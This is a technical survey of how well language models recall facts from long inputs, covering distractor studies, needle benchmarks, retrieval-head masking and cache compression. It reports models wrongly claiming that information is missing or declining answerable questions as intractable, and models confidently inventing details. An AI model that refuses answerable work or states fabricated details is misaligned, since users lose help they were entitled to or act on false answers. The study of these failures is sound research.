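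Dilution would predict this pattern. A sentence that resembles the question less has a smaller advantage over the surrounding text, so less added text is needed to obscure it. However, Hong and colleagues did not examine the models' internals and do not claim to know the mechanism.

They also added distractors. One gave a college professor's best advice, for example, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Some lowered accuracy far more than others, and the differences grew with the length of the text. The dilution formula does not explain that growth, because under the formula neutral filler lowers the weights of the right sentence and the distractor by the same factor. The right sentence should therefore keep its advantage however much filler there is.

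All 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when they left the essays and papers intact. This is surprising, because one would expect a stray sentence about writing advice to stand out more in a coherent essay. The report does not explain the result.

Model families failed in different ways. With distractors present, the Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 often said that they could find no answer. The GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often confidently. Hong and colleagues saw a similar difference when they asked 306 questions about long chat histories. Every model did much better with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens, than with the full history of about 113,000. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained. Asked how many days had passed between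 a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did. Weak recall can thus lead a model either to invent an answer or to say wrongly that the information is missing, and a count of wrong answers misses the second kind of failure.

In another test, models had to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word. Every model copied less accurately as the run grew. Most of the Gemini models began to add words that were not in the input, typically once the input reached about 500 to 750 words. Because the answer was as long as the input, the models may have lost track of their own output as much as of the input.

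Hong and colleagues attribute their results to input length alone. They checked that nothing else in the surrounding text answered the question, but they also chose hidden sentences that matched a common topic in that text. Adding essays therefore added passages about writing, which increased the number of partial matches. The full chat histories also contained some distractors.

### Length or competitors?

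*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports a direct test on five small models, which held the length of the text fixed and changed only its content. (This is not the Liu who led the 2023 study of position.) Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The rest of the text was either neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, or sentences of the same form as the code sentence about 51 different nouns.

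With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. With competing sentences, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu also recorded how much attention eight selected heads gave to the right sentence. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the right answer's loss of probability, depending on the model, while length explained 2% to 8%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loss stayed near zero until the right sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. So losing attention seems to go with losing the answer, but neutral filler did little damage, presumably because it gets such low attention scores.

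Many of the competing sentences contradicted the right one. A sentence giving the forest's code doesn't, because like the contract's breach clause, it contains a real value that answers a different question. But if a sentence gives the river a second code, no answer is clearly right. Nearly all of the measured loss came from such contradictions. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97% to 100% without a contradiction and 25% to 52% with at least one. A text of 32,000 tokens had about 50 rival codes for the river, so even 11% accuracy is much better than picking one at random.

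Every competing text of 4,096 tokens or more contained a contradiction, so Liu could not measure whether sentences like the breach clause lower accuracy in longer texts. They did in Chroma's experiment, which used much larger models. Together, the two studies suggest that a contract padded with irrelevant annexes is less of a problem than one with many similar notice periods, and that an amended contract that still contains the old notice period may be the hardest of the three.

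### When a model can recite the evidence

So far the difficulty has been finding the fact. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length still lowers accuracy when a model can find everything it needs. They took short problems, put the necessary information at the start and the question at the end, and filled the gap with unrelated essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question, and counted only an exact copy as correct. The table compares results on the original short problems and on 30,000-token versions, for two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

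| Model and task | Correct answers, short | Correct answers, long | Exact recitations, short | Exact recitations, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 96% | 11% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, school mathematics | 88% | 76% | 99% | 89% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 63% | 39% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama, programming | 57% | 10% | 100% | 89% |
| Mistral, adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 68% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
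| Mistral, school mathematics | 71% | 36% | 95% | 85% |
| Mistral, multiple choice | 54% | 34% | 97% | 69% |
| Mistral, programming | 35% | 0% | 82% | 91% |

Du and colleagues tested five models and report losses of 13.9% to 85%, measured in percentage points. Llama lost 85 points on adding numbers, but its recitation also got worse on that task. The most convincing cases are Llama on multiple choice and Mistral on adding numbers and programming, because recitation held steady or improved. Mistral's results still call for caution because 30,000 tokens nearly fills its 32,000-token window.

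The researchers then replaced the essays with 30,000 blank spaces to remove the distraction, but the two open models still lost between 7 and 48 points, depending on the task. When the information was moved after the blanks, next to the question, the models still lost up to 20 points. In the strictest version, the researchers masked the filler so that no token could attend to it and only the gap in position numbers remained. The models still lost between 7.9 and 50 points. Dilution cannot explain this result, because masked tokens add nothing to the softmax sum.

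The three closed models mostly lost less accuracy with blanks. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points, and Gemini 2.0 improved on school mathematics. But Claude's multiple-choice score fell by 67.6 points, far more than any other closed model's. Its published results on two other tasks are identical to the last decimal place, so the table may contain an error.

Liu disputes what the masked test measures. In the task with the river's code, masking neutral filler cut accuracy to about half at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same filler visible had almost no effect. Masking creates a long jump in position numbers with nothing in between, which never occurs in training and may cause the drop. Long runs of blanks are probably unusual in training too. On multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens of filler, a small Qwen model scored 57.5% with neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with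 blanks, against 59.1% with no filler. The controls meant to remove distraction therefore lowered accuracy more than neutral text did. Liu did not test neutral text on these questions at greater lengths, and accepts that length may still hurt reasoning.

This criticism does not undermine the recitation results, because the filler there was ordinary essays. They show that a model can have access to a fact and still not use it. One of the examples with blanks illustrates this. The problem stated that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 plus 46, then asked for x3 after 25,000 blank spaces. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and concluded that nobody could work out x3 without more information. Better search would not have prevented this failure to answer, because the model had already found the value.

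Still, a model that can recite a passage may not have looked up the right numbers when it had to add them. When a model copies text, each word it writes helps it find the next, but adding three of 50 numbers takes three separate look-ups. The recitations also came from different runs than the answers. Some of these errors could therefore be failures to find the numbers.

Long inputs may also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text can shorten Qwen3.5-27B's written reasoning by 18%, and that longer inputs cut it by half. In a follow-up on 30 olympiad-style problems, accuracy dropped mainly on the medium and hard ones. A model that stops reasoning early has less chance to notice that it misread a clause or skipped a condition.

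Du and colleagues' remedy is to have the model copy out the relevant passages, then answer from the copy alone. On school mathematics at about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain was unrelated to length, since the same procedure raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without any filler. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a test of questions about collections of documents, but nothing on the easier half of that test at 128,000 tokens.

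The remedy works only if the copy is accurate and complete. If the model copies the breach clause but leaves out the notice clause, the second step cannot recover the 90 days. Du and colleagues did not report the open models' results on the document test because failures to find the right passages lowered those models' scores.

### Newer models

Stronger models seem to tolerate irrelevant text better. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) cut long test inputs to a quarter of their length by removing only text irrelevant to the answer. On a test that scatters simple facts about people and objects through passages from old books, the cut raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 barely changed, at about 73% and 94%. On a test that asks models to trace links through a network, with inputs typically 68,000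 tokens long, no model's score changed by a statistically significant amount.

Arjmandi attributes the flat results to a ceiling, but Opus was still wrong on more than a quarter of the first test. The breakdown by question suggests another reason. On questions that needed one fact, Opus scored 100% without filler and nearly as well with inputs of 32,000 tokens. On questions that needed two facts, it scored 90% without filler and about 40% at 32,000 tokens, and cutting those inputs to a quarter of their length did not help. Each of these figures rests on only 20 questions. If they hold up, removing most of the filler does not restore accuracy on harder questions because the filler that remains is enough to lower it.

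Other recent work also finds that length matters less than what the model has to do with the text. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small items to process in one prompt. Performance fell as the number of items grew, but padding each item with noise made little difference. On *CL-bench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn new material from a text and apply it, every model did worse with longer texts, however much it reasoned. However, the longer texts also contained more to learn. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on the basic versions of tasks with 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions.

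## One fact or many: what recall tests measure

A needle test hides one or more facts in a long text and asks a model for them. The developer Greg Kamradt (2023) published one in *Needle In A Haystack*, and most later tests are meant to be harder versions of it. Loom-Scope's *NIAH*, a page in a testing toolkit's manual, describes the procedure: place a random fact in a long text, ask the model for it, then repeat at other depths and lengths. This produces a grid of scores. *LLM Context Length Testing* is the grid for a version of GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window. Most of its scores are 100%, and the others range from 0% to 85%. In 2024, researchers at the chip company NVIDIA ran the same kind of test on 17 models, and nearly all of them scored almost perfectly.

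The test is easy for several reasons. Kamradt hid his needle, the sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park, in a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) object in *One Thousand and One Pairs* that a needle is easier to retrieve when it is unrelated to its surroundings. The question, about the best thing to do in San Francisco, also repeats the needle's words, and the answer needs nothing else from the text. In the dilution formula, such a needle would have a very large lead $D$ over the other tokens. The equivalent in the supply contract would be a sandwich recipe on page 100. Missing it would reveal a serious problem, but a model that finds it may still miss the notice clause.

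### Several facts, linked facts and effective length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from NVIDIA, has 13 harder tasks. The researchers used artificial text because they could make it any length and parametric knowledge would help models little. A typical needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345". The harder versions add magic numbers for other words, give several numbers for the same word, or require the model to look up several words at once.

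Other tasks require more than looking things up. In one, scattered lines state that X1 is 12345, that X2 equals X1 and that X3 equals X2, and the model must name every variable with the value 12345. Contracts have similar chains. For example, a clause refers to "the Notice Period", and a definition on page 4 refers to a schedule that contains the number. In the aggregation tasks, the model must name the most frequent words in a long list, so no single passage contains the answer. In the remaining tasks, the model must answer ordinary questions, with the relevant paragraphs placed among others from the same dataset.

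RULER's score is the share of the expected words or numbers that appear in the response. To prevent refusals and explanations, Hsieh and colleagues supplied the opening words of each answer. A model that had not found the number therefore started partway through a sentence that gives one, so we can learn almost nothing about abstention from RULER scores.

Hsieh and colleagues define a model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average score over the 13 tasks exceeds 85.6%. They chose that threshold because it is what Llama2-7B, a small 2023 model, scored at 4,000 tokens. The models in the table are all old, but their results show how the definition works.

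| Model | Claimed window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 32,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,000,000 | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 94.8% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 32,000 | 95.5% | 87.4% | 77.0% |
| LWM 7B | 1,000,000 | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 69.1% | 65.0% |

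The larger Llama model has twice the effective length of the smaller one but does worse at 128,000 tokens. The smaller model missed the threshold at 64,000 tokens by less than a point. LWM lost 17 points between the shortest and longest inputs, far fewer than Llama 3.1 70B, but it has almost no effective length because it started below the threshold. The threshold applies to the average score, so a model could pass with 7% on two tasks if it were perfect on the other eleven. An effective length therefore means little unless you know the task and the required accuracy.

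Hsieh and colleagues examined the errors of one model, Yi-34B, in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. When the whole text consisted of other magic numbers, its score fell by about 40 points at the longest length, and it often returned a number located near the right one in the text. When several numbers were assigned to one word, it often repeated some and left out others. When it was asked to name the most common words in a list, more than 80% of its output at 128,000 tokens was copied from the worked example in the prompt. Another model, Mistral 7B, sometimes named "the", "an" and "a" as the most common words, which is true of English but not of the list it was given.

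### Questions that share no words with the text

Someone asking whether the company can end the supply contract early may use none of the words in the relevant clause, which probably refers to "termination for convenience". *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a needle test for this situation. In one hidden sentence, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to connect the opera house with Dresden, because the question and the sentence share almost no words.

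GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. The short-text score shows that the model had learned the opera house's location, but in the longer texts it more often failed to use that fact to find the sentence. When Modarressi and colleagues let the question share words with the hidden sentence, accuracy was 98.5%. This fits the dilution account, as did Chroma's results with loosely worded sentences.

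Small models from the past two years still show the gap. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested the same models on NoLiMa and on RULER's question-answering tasks. As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa, but only from 85.2% to 75.4% on RULER. The paper's method, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised the score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 17.2% to 29.1% on NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens. At least some of the loss therefore seems to come from how attention searches the text, not from missing knowledge.

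Hsieh and colleagues define effective length using a fixed threshold of 85.6%, while Modarressi and colleagues use 85% of the model's own score in short texts. For GPT-4o, this relative threshold is about 84%, which puts the model's effective length on NoLiMa below 32,000 tokens. The two definitions can give very different lengths for the same model. On the RULER questions, Qwen3-4B never reaches 85.6%, so its effective length is less than 4,000 tokens under the fixed threshold. Under the relative threshold, it is 32,000 tokens if the model's score at 4,000 tokens is used as the baseline.

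A model could answer a NoLiMa question correctly by guessing the right name. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the test to texts of up to a million characters and requires the model to cite the sentences that support its answer. In some versions, a second hidden sentence supplies the connecting fact, and in others that sentence contradicts common knowledge. In the Dresden example, it might put the opera house in another city, so a model that still answered "Dresden" would be relying on its training instead of the text.

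### Telling near-identical passages apart

A contract amended three times may contain four versions of its notice clause. Answering a question about the notice period under the second amendment requires one particular version, but almost every word of the question fits all four. *Michelangelo*, by Vodrahalli, Ontanon and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), introduced a test that poses this kind of problem, called MRCR, for multi-round coreference resolution. OpenAI later published its own version.

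In OpenAI's version, the text is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing. Two, four or eight of the requests are the same, such as requests for a poem on a given subject, and the model must reproduce, say, the second of those poems. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, point out that no needle stands out, because the other pieces of writing come from the same source, and they describe MRCR as mainly a test of basic counting. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the original, so a model that returns the wrong poem can get some credit, and a score of 96% does not mean that 96% of the answers were right.

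GPT-5 scored 95.2% with two needles and 128,000 tokens, according to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, a leaderboard of results that developers report about their own models. The nine models on it averaged 52.8%.

### Counting over a whole text

In all of these tests except RULER's aggregation tasks, most of the text is irrelevant. Bertsch and colleagues built OOLONG for questions that depend on all or a large part of the text. One half of the test uses collections of short items, such as text messages, each with a date and a user number. A model may have to count the spam messages, name the user who sent the most, or work out whether spam became more common after a certain date. Each item is easy to classify, and the researchers removed the few that two weaker models both got wrong. At 128,000 tokens, a collection holds about 2,100 text messages.

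Labels, dates and names must match exactly, but a number gets partial credit. If the right count is $y$ and the model answers $\hat{y}$, the score is

$$0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$$

An answer that is off by one scores 0.75, and one that is off by five scores 0.24. Some average scores on the collections of short items were:

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9% | 81.9% | 62.4% |
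| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 76.1% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 56.8% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 47.3% | 23.1% |

If we define effective length as the longest context at which a model keeps at least 85% of its score at 8,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 both have an effective length of 32,000 tokens on this task. Nearly all the models in the study accept at least 200,000 tokens.

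Most of the difficulty must lie in picking out the relevant items and adding them up, rather than in labelling them. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether models did worse on longer texts because there were more items to mislabel. When they wrote the correct label next to every item, scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and longer texts did not consistently benefit more.

The other half of OOLONG uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. One question might be how many dice rolls an episode contained, which fans had already counted by hand. An episode averages 55,000 tokens. When the input grew from one episode to three, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 64.7% to 54.1% and GPT-5's fell from 58.7% to 36.5%. Giving GPT-5 a search tool instead of the full transcript lowered its score by 16 to 18 points.

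Since the show is popular, the researchers also checked whether models knew the answers from training. They asked three models 100 of the questions without the transcripts, three times each, and told them to answer even if unsure. In the best run, a model got six right. No model gave the same number all three times for any question, so the correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

### How single misses add up

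Suppose a model recalls each fact with probability $p$, and that missing one fact makes it neither more nor less likely to miss another. The probability that it recalls all of $n$ facts is then

$$P(\text{all } n) = p^n$$

| Recall of each fact | All of 10 facts | All of 30 facts | All of 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
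| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

A model that misses one fact in fifty looks excellent on a single-needle test. But if it fills in a thirty-entry summary of the supply contract, at least one entry will be wrong or missing almost half the time. To get all thirty right 95% of the time, it would have to recall each one 99.8% of the time.

But real misses are not independent. Some failures affect every fact at once. On OOLONG's collections of short items at 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, often describing the rest as impossible or intractable. Gemini 3 Pro ran out of room for its reasoning on 45% of the questions and returned nothing. Other failures spread from one fact to the next in a chain. A model that overlooks the line stating that X2 equals X1 also has no basis for including X3.

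When misses cluster like this, the chance of a complete answer is higher than $p^n$. If a model lost all ten facts in 2% of documents and none in the others, it would recall each fact 98% of the time and the complete set 98% of the time. At the other extreme, if recall of each fact were the same but no document had more than one miss, 20% of documents would be missing a fact. So with 98% recall of each fact, the chance of getting all ten is between 80% and 98%, and the chance of getting all thirty is between 40% and 98%.

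A bigger problem with the formula is that $p$ changes with the task. Yi-34B's score on RULER fell by about 15 points when it had to look up the numbers for eight words at once instead of one. RULER gives credit for each number found, so independent misses at a constant rate would have left the score unchanged. Yi must have recalled each number less reliably when it had to find eight. Arjmandi's results for Claude Opus 4.7 are similar. The model recalled single facts at 32,000 tokens almost perfectly, so the formula would give near-perfect scores on questions that need two, but in a small sample it got only about 40% of those right. A recall rate from a single-needle test is therefore probably too high to use in the formula, and the results in the table above are optimistic in that respect.

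### Why a missing item is hard to notice

Suppose the contract has six notice periods, and a manager asks for all of them. The model lists five. The manager checks these against the contract and finds them correct. Only someone who reads the whole contract, or already knows there should be six, will discover the omission. A single answer is much easier to check, because the manager can ask for the clause and read it.

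The omission is probably harder for the model to detect too. A sentence that begins "The notice period is" is incomplete without a value, but a list missing its sixth item still reads as complete. If no attention head picked up the sixth clause, ending the list after five items is a natural continuation.

If the manager asks only how many notice periods there are, the answer "five" doesn't show which ones the model found. The number is also a fabricated detail, even though the model may have correctly counted the clauses it found without inventing any.

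Omissions also distort a count more than mislabelling does. Suppose that half of 2,100 text messages are spam and that a model mislabels 1% of all the messages at random. It will make about 21 mistakes, some raising the count and others lowering it. The count will be exactly right about 9% of the time, and the average OOLONG score for such a question will be about 0.45. If the model instead labels everything correctly but overlooks 1% of the spam, every mistake lowers the count. The count will be about ten too low, and the average score will be about 0.07.

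Models also differ in how often a failure to aggregate leads to a wrong answer that a reader might believe. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of OOLONG's questions and got 44.5% of those right. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 46% of all the questions, compared with about 15% for GPT-5.2, which refused far more often. GPT-5 scores much higher on the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 might be safer for a manager who would act on its answers.

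### The leading models in late 2026

The best published result on a multiple-needle test is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that on MRCR with eight needles, the model scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to a million, compared with 91.5% and 73.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Simon Willison, a developer who writes about new models, commented that OpenAI may have "vanquished" one of the ongoing challenges. The reported scores are the best at any setting for how long the model reasons, so everyday use may give worse results. They also don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which has since replaced GPT-6 Astra.

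OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for the Claude or Gemini models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and others on 14 benchmarks, none of which is a long-context recall test. We therefore can't tell from these reports which of the three companies' models has the best recall.

In June 2026, Anthropic published long-context scores for Claude Mythos 5, a sibling of Fable 5, on GraphWalks, a test that gives the model a long list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model must find every point a given number of steps from a starting point. Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, compared with 85.9 and 68.1 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. The website Agentpedia reproduces these scores from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and jc-aiwiki, another site that collects model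 scores, gives the same figures for a million tokens.

In another version of GraphWalks, the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on it at a million tokens, 18 points higher than on the version with several steps. The texts were equally long, so the gap comes from the task. A model has to search the whole list in both versions, but when there are several steps, missing a link early on can also make it miss every point beyond that link.

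GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores also come from a task with a single target. The model has to tell one passage from up to seven others like it, which is much harder than finding a sentence about a sandwich in an essay, but it does not have to combine information. GPT-5.2 also did very well on MRCR, and Bertsch and colleagues were surprised that it scored well below GPT-5 on OOLONG, mainly because it refused so many questions. Their published table includes neither GPT-6 Astra nor any model from the Fable or Gemini 4 families.

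## From a failed recall to an invented detail

A recall score counts a missed fact as an error, whatever the model wrote instead. To explain why a model wrote "60 days", researchers have to find the parts of the model that carry a fact from the text into the answer, and then see what determines the answer when those parts fail.

### The heads that copy facts

Wu and colleagues, the team that hid the sandwich sentence, proposed in 2024 that a small group of attention heads does the copying. They recorded every head's attention while a model wrote out the answer to a needle test. A head got credit for a token of the hidden sentence if, at the moment the model wrote that token, the head gave its highest weight to the same token inside the hidden sentence. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copied, then

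$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Suppose the hidden sentence is the ten-token notice clause. When the model writes "90", a head counts as having copied that token if its highest weight is on the "90" on page 100. If it also copies eight of the other tokens, it scores 0.9. A head that gives the right "90" only its second-highest weight gets no credit for that token.

Wu and colleagues ran about 600 tests on each model, combining three hidden sentences, 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, and ten positions. They called a head a retrieval head if its average score across these tests was above 0.1. In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen 1.5), 3% to 6% of the heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% scored zero.

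These heads seem to form during a model's original training. After further training to follow instructions or accept longer texts, mostly the same heads did the copying. The heads' scores in the original and later versions had a correlation above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between models of different families.

The researchers then masked heads, cancelling their output so that it didn't reach the rest of the network. When they masked the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Masking 50 random heads did much less harm. The masked models still wrote fluently. One answered that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to go to the beach, with no sign in its wording that it had failed to retrieve the sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park.

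Retrieval heads also matter outside needle tests. Masking Mistral 7B's retrieval heads lowered its F1 by up to 23.1% on questions about news articles too recent for its training data. On three standard question sets, masking made little difference when the model answered immediately but a large difference when it wrote out its reasoning first. While reasoning, the model has to keep referring back to the wording of the question, and the masked model failed to do this.

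The retrieval score detects only literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that it can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, for example when a model paraphrases a clause. Masking can also impair more than recall. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) masked the top heads of Llama-3.1-8B and found that it solved fewer than 10% of mathematics problems with more than 60 heads masked. Some of that loss may again come from losing track of the question, but heavily masked models also lapse into incoherent repetition. A low needle score after heavy masking can therefore reflect general damage as well as lost recall.

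### Newer models and other designs

Ma and Okazaki found retrieval heads in newer models as well, but not always as concentrated. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few heads had most of the high scores. The scores were more spread out in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B, where Ma and Okazaki think the unmasked heads partly make up for the masked ones. Their evidence is indirect, because it comes from training models to avoid the kind of answer that a masked model gives, which helped Llama most.

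Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, identified the copying heads separately for each token the model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. Much of the group changed from one token to the next. When Lin and colleagues masked up to 20 of the heads that were copying at each step, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Some of the usual retrieval heads took over the copying but could not restore the answer. Masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list reduced accuracy far less.

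That comparison favours the changing group, because the method finds and removes the heads that are about to supply the right token. It still shows that a fixed list only captures which heads matter on average. It also suggests how a model can copy one word of a fact and lose the next, since different heads may carry the two words.

Many recent open models use ordinary attention in only some of their layers. The other layers compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state, which needs fewer computing resources but loses detail. Recall in these hybrid models seems to depend almost entirely on the remaining attention. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed the attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba models, and recall fell to zero. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for nearly perfect recall. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM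 Hybrids* (2026) describes a small Llama model rebuilt with 20 attention heads and 492 heads that use a fixed-size state. When the researchers disabled heads one at a time, 11 of the 20 proved critical for recall, compared with 5 of the 492.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) found that the layers that use less computation than attention in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 models build the query that attention uses to search the text. When they disabled the layers that build this query in Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer that normally finds the fact gave the right entry 6% of its weight instead of 83%. The model still answered correctly because later layers repeated the search. Smaller models had less backup, and accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a Granite model with a billion parameters.

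As far as these studies show, nobody has published a masking experiment of this kind on the leading commercial models, and outsiders would need access to the weights to run one. If larger models have more backup, as the Qwen3.5 results suggest, losing a few heads would affect them less.

### What the heads do in each kind of error

Wu and colleagues saw three kinds of error in their needle tests: partial recall, wrong extraction and fabrication. They do not report how often each occurred, but they describe what the retrieval heads were doing.

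In partial recall, only some heads copy their part of the fact. The 12 strongest retrieval heads of one Llama 2 model copied something in every test, while weaker ones responded only to certain words, such as "in Dolores Park". Once researchers had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, the model began to give partial answers. The remaining heads could still supply the detail about the sandwich, but not the whole sentence. In the contract example, the model would give the 90 days but leave out the anniversary.

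Ma and Okazaki asked Llama-3.1-8B to introduce Chengdu Push Biotechnology, a company at No. 8 Wuke West Second Road. When they masked the model's retrieval heads, it called the company "Chengdu" and put its factory at No. 8, Wuke Road. When they masked the same number of other heads, it gave the name and address correctly. The request was only a sentence long, so the model needs these heads even for a short text. A shortened address is also hard to spot as an error, because every word that remains is right.

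In wrong extraction, the heads are active but attend to the wrong passage. This happened in models with no heads masked, so it does not require disabled heads. The heads copy accurately, so the answer is a real value that belongs to something else, such as the contract's 30 days for remedying a breach.

When a model fabricates a detail, the retrieval heads mostly attend to the first token of the text, the usual attention sink. Wu and colleagues also saw this in unmasked models that failed to find the needle. The first token presumably carries little information, so heads that attend to it add little to the answer, and the rest of the network determines what the model writes.

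The softmax example from the supply contract shows how a sink could separate the last two errors. The "90" scored 4, the "30" of the breach clause scored 2, and an unrelated word scored 0. Suppose the first token of the contract always scores 3. If the notice clause is missing, the first token gets 71% of the weight and the "30" gets 26%, so the head passes on little of use. But if the breach clause is worded more like the question and scores 4, the "30" gets 72%, and the head copies it as readily as it would have copied the right figure. On this account, the model fabricates a detail when the match is poor and extracts the wrong one when it finds a good match in the wrong place.

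This also qualifies what the three-token example suggested about absence. A head with a sink can put its weight there when nothing matches, so a failed search can leave a trace in its attention, though the model may not use that trace.

### What fills the gap

When the attention heads retrieve nothing useful, the model can base its answer on parametric knowledge, the type of answer the question calls for, or other values in the text.

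**Parametric knowledge.** The advice to visit the Golden Gate Bridge came from a model with its retrieval heads completely masked. The question still contained the words "San Francisco", and many texts about the city mention the bridge. The hidden sentence normally outweighs that association, but when the model can't retrieve the sentence, it gives the most familiar answer. Wu and colleagues had chosen hidden sentences that models could not guess, so the substitution was easy to see.

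A question that begins with "who" calls for a person, so a model can give the right type of answer even when it can't recall the right person. Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Compression-Aware Abstention*, asked Qwen2.5-7B who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer in the text was Mike Medavoy, but the researchers had removed the few tokens that spelled out his name. The model answered "Kevin Smith", which is less obviously wrong than a date or a city would have been. A well-known film director has that name, so it may have come from training, but the question and the surrounding text had already narrowed the choice to someone in the film business.

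The experiment imitated a common way to save memory. While a model works, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache. Llama 2 7B needs more than 50 gigabytes to cache 100,000 tokens. Compression software deletes the entries that seem least important, which may include a name that matters only for one question. In the main test, Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari used such software to choose which tokens to delete, then gave the model the remaining text. The deletions removed evidence needed for the answer in 366 cases, and the model gave a confident wrong answer in 232 of these (63%). The researchers had not told the model that it could abstain.

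When they compressed the actual cache, the model correctly answered only 4 of the 97 questions whose answer words had survived. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) reports that compression also makes some instructions in a prompt fade faster than others, and that the model then ignores those instructions without warning.

**Other values in the text.** Zeng and colleagues gave models a list of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one word. They ran a model on a question about one word, such as "cherry", and saved the output of the layers that build the query. They then inserted that output while the model processed a question about another word, such as "mango", without changing the list or the visible question. In 97% to 99% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B gave the value of the first word, which is "steel" in this example.

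The lookup worked, but it used the wrong query. This suggests one way a model could report the breach period as the notice period even when its retrieval heads work correctly. But the experiment forced the error, so it does not show how often models build a wrong query on their own.

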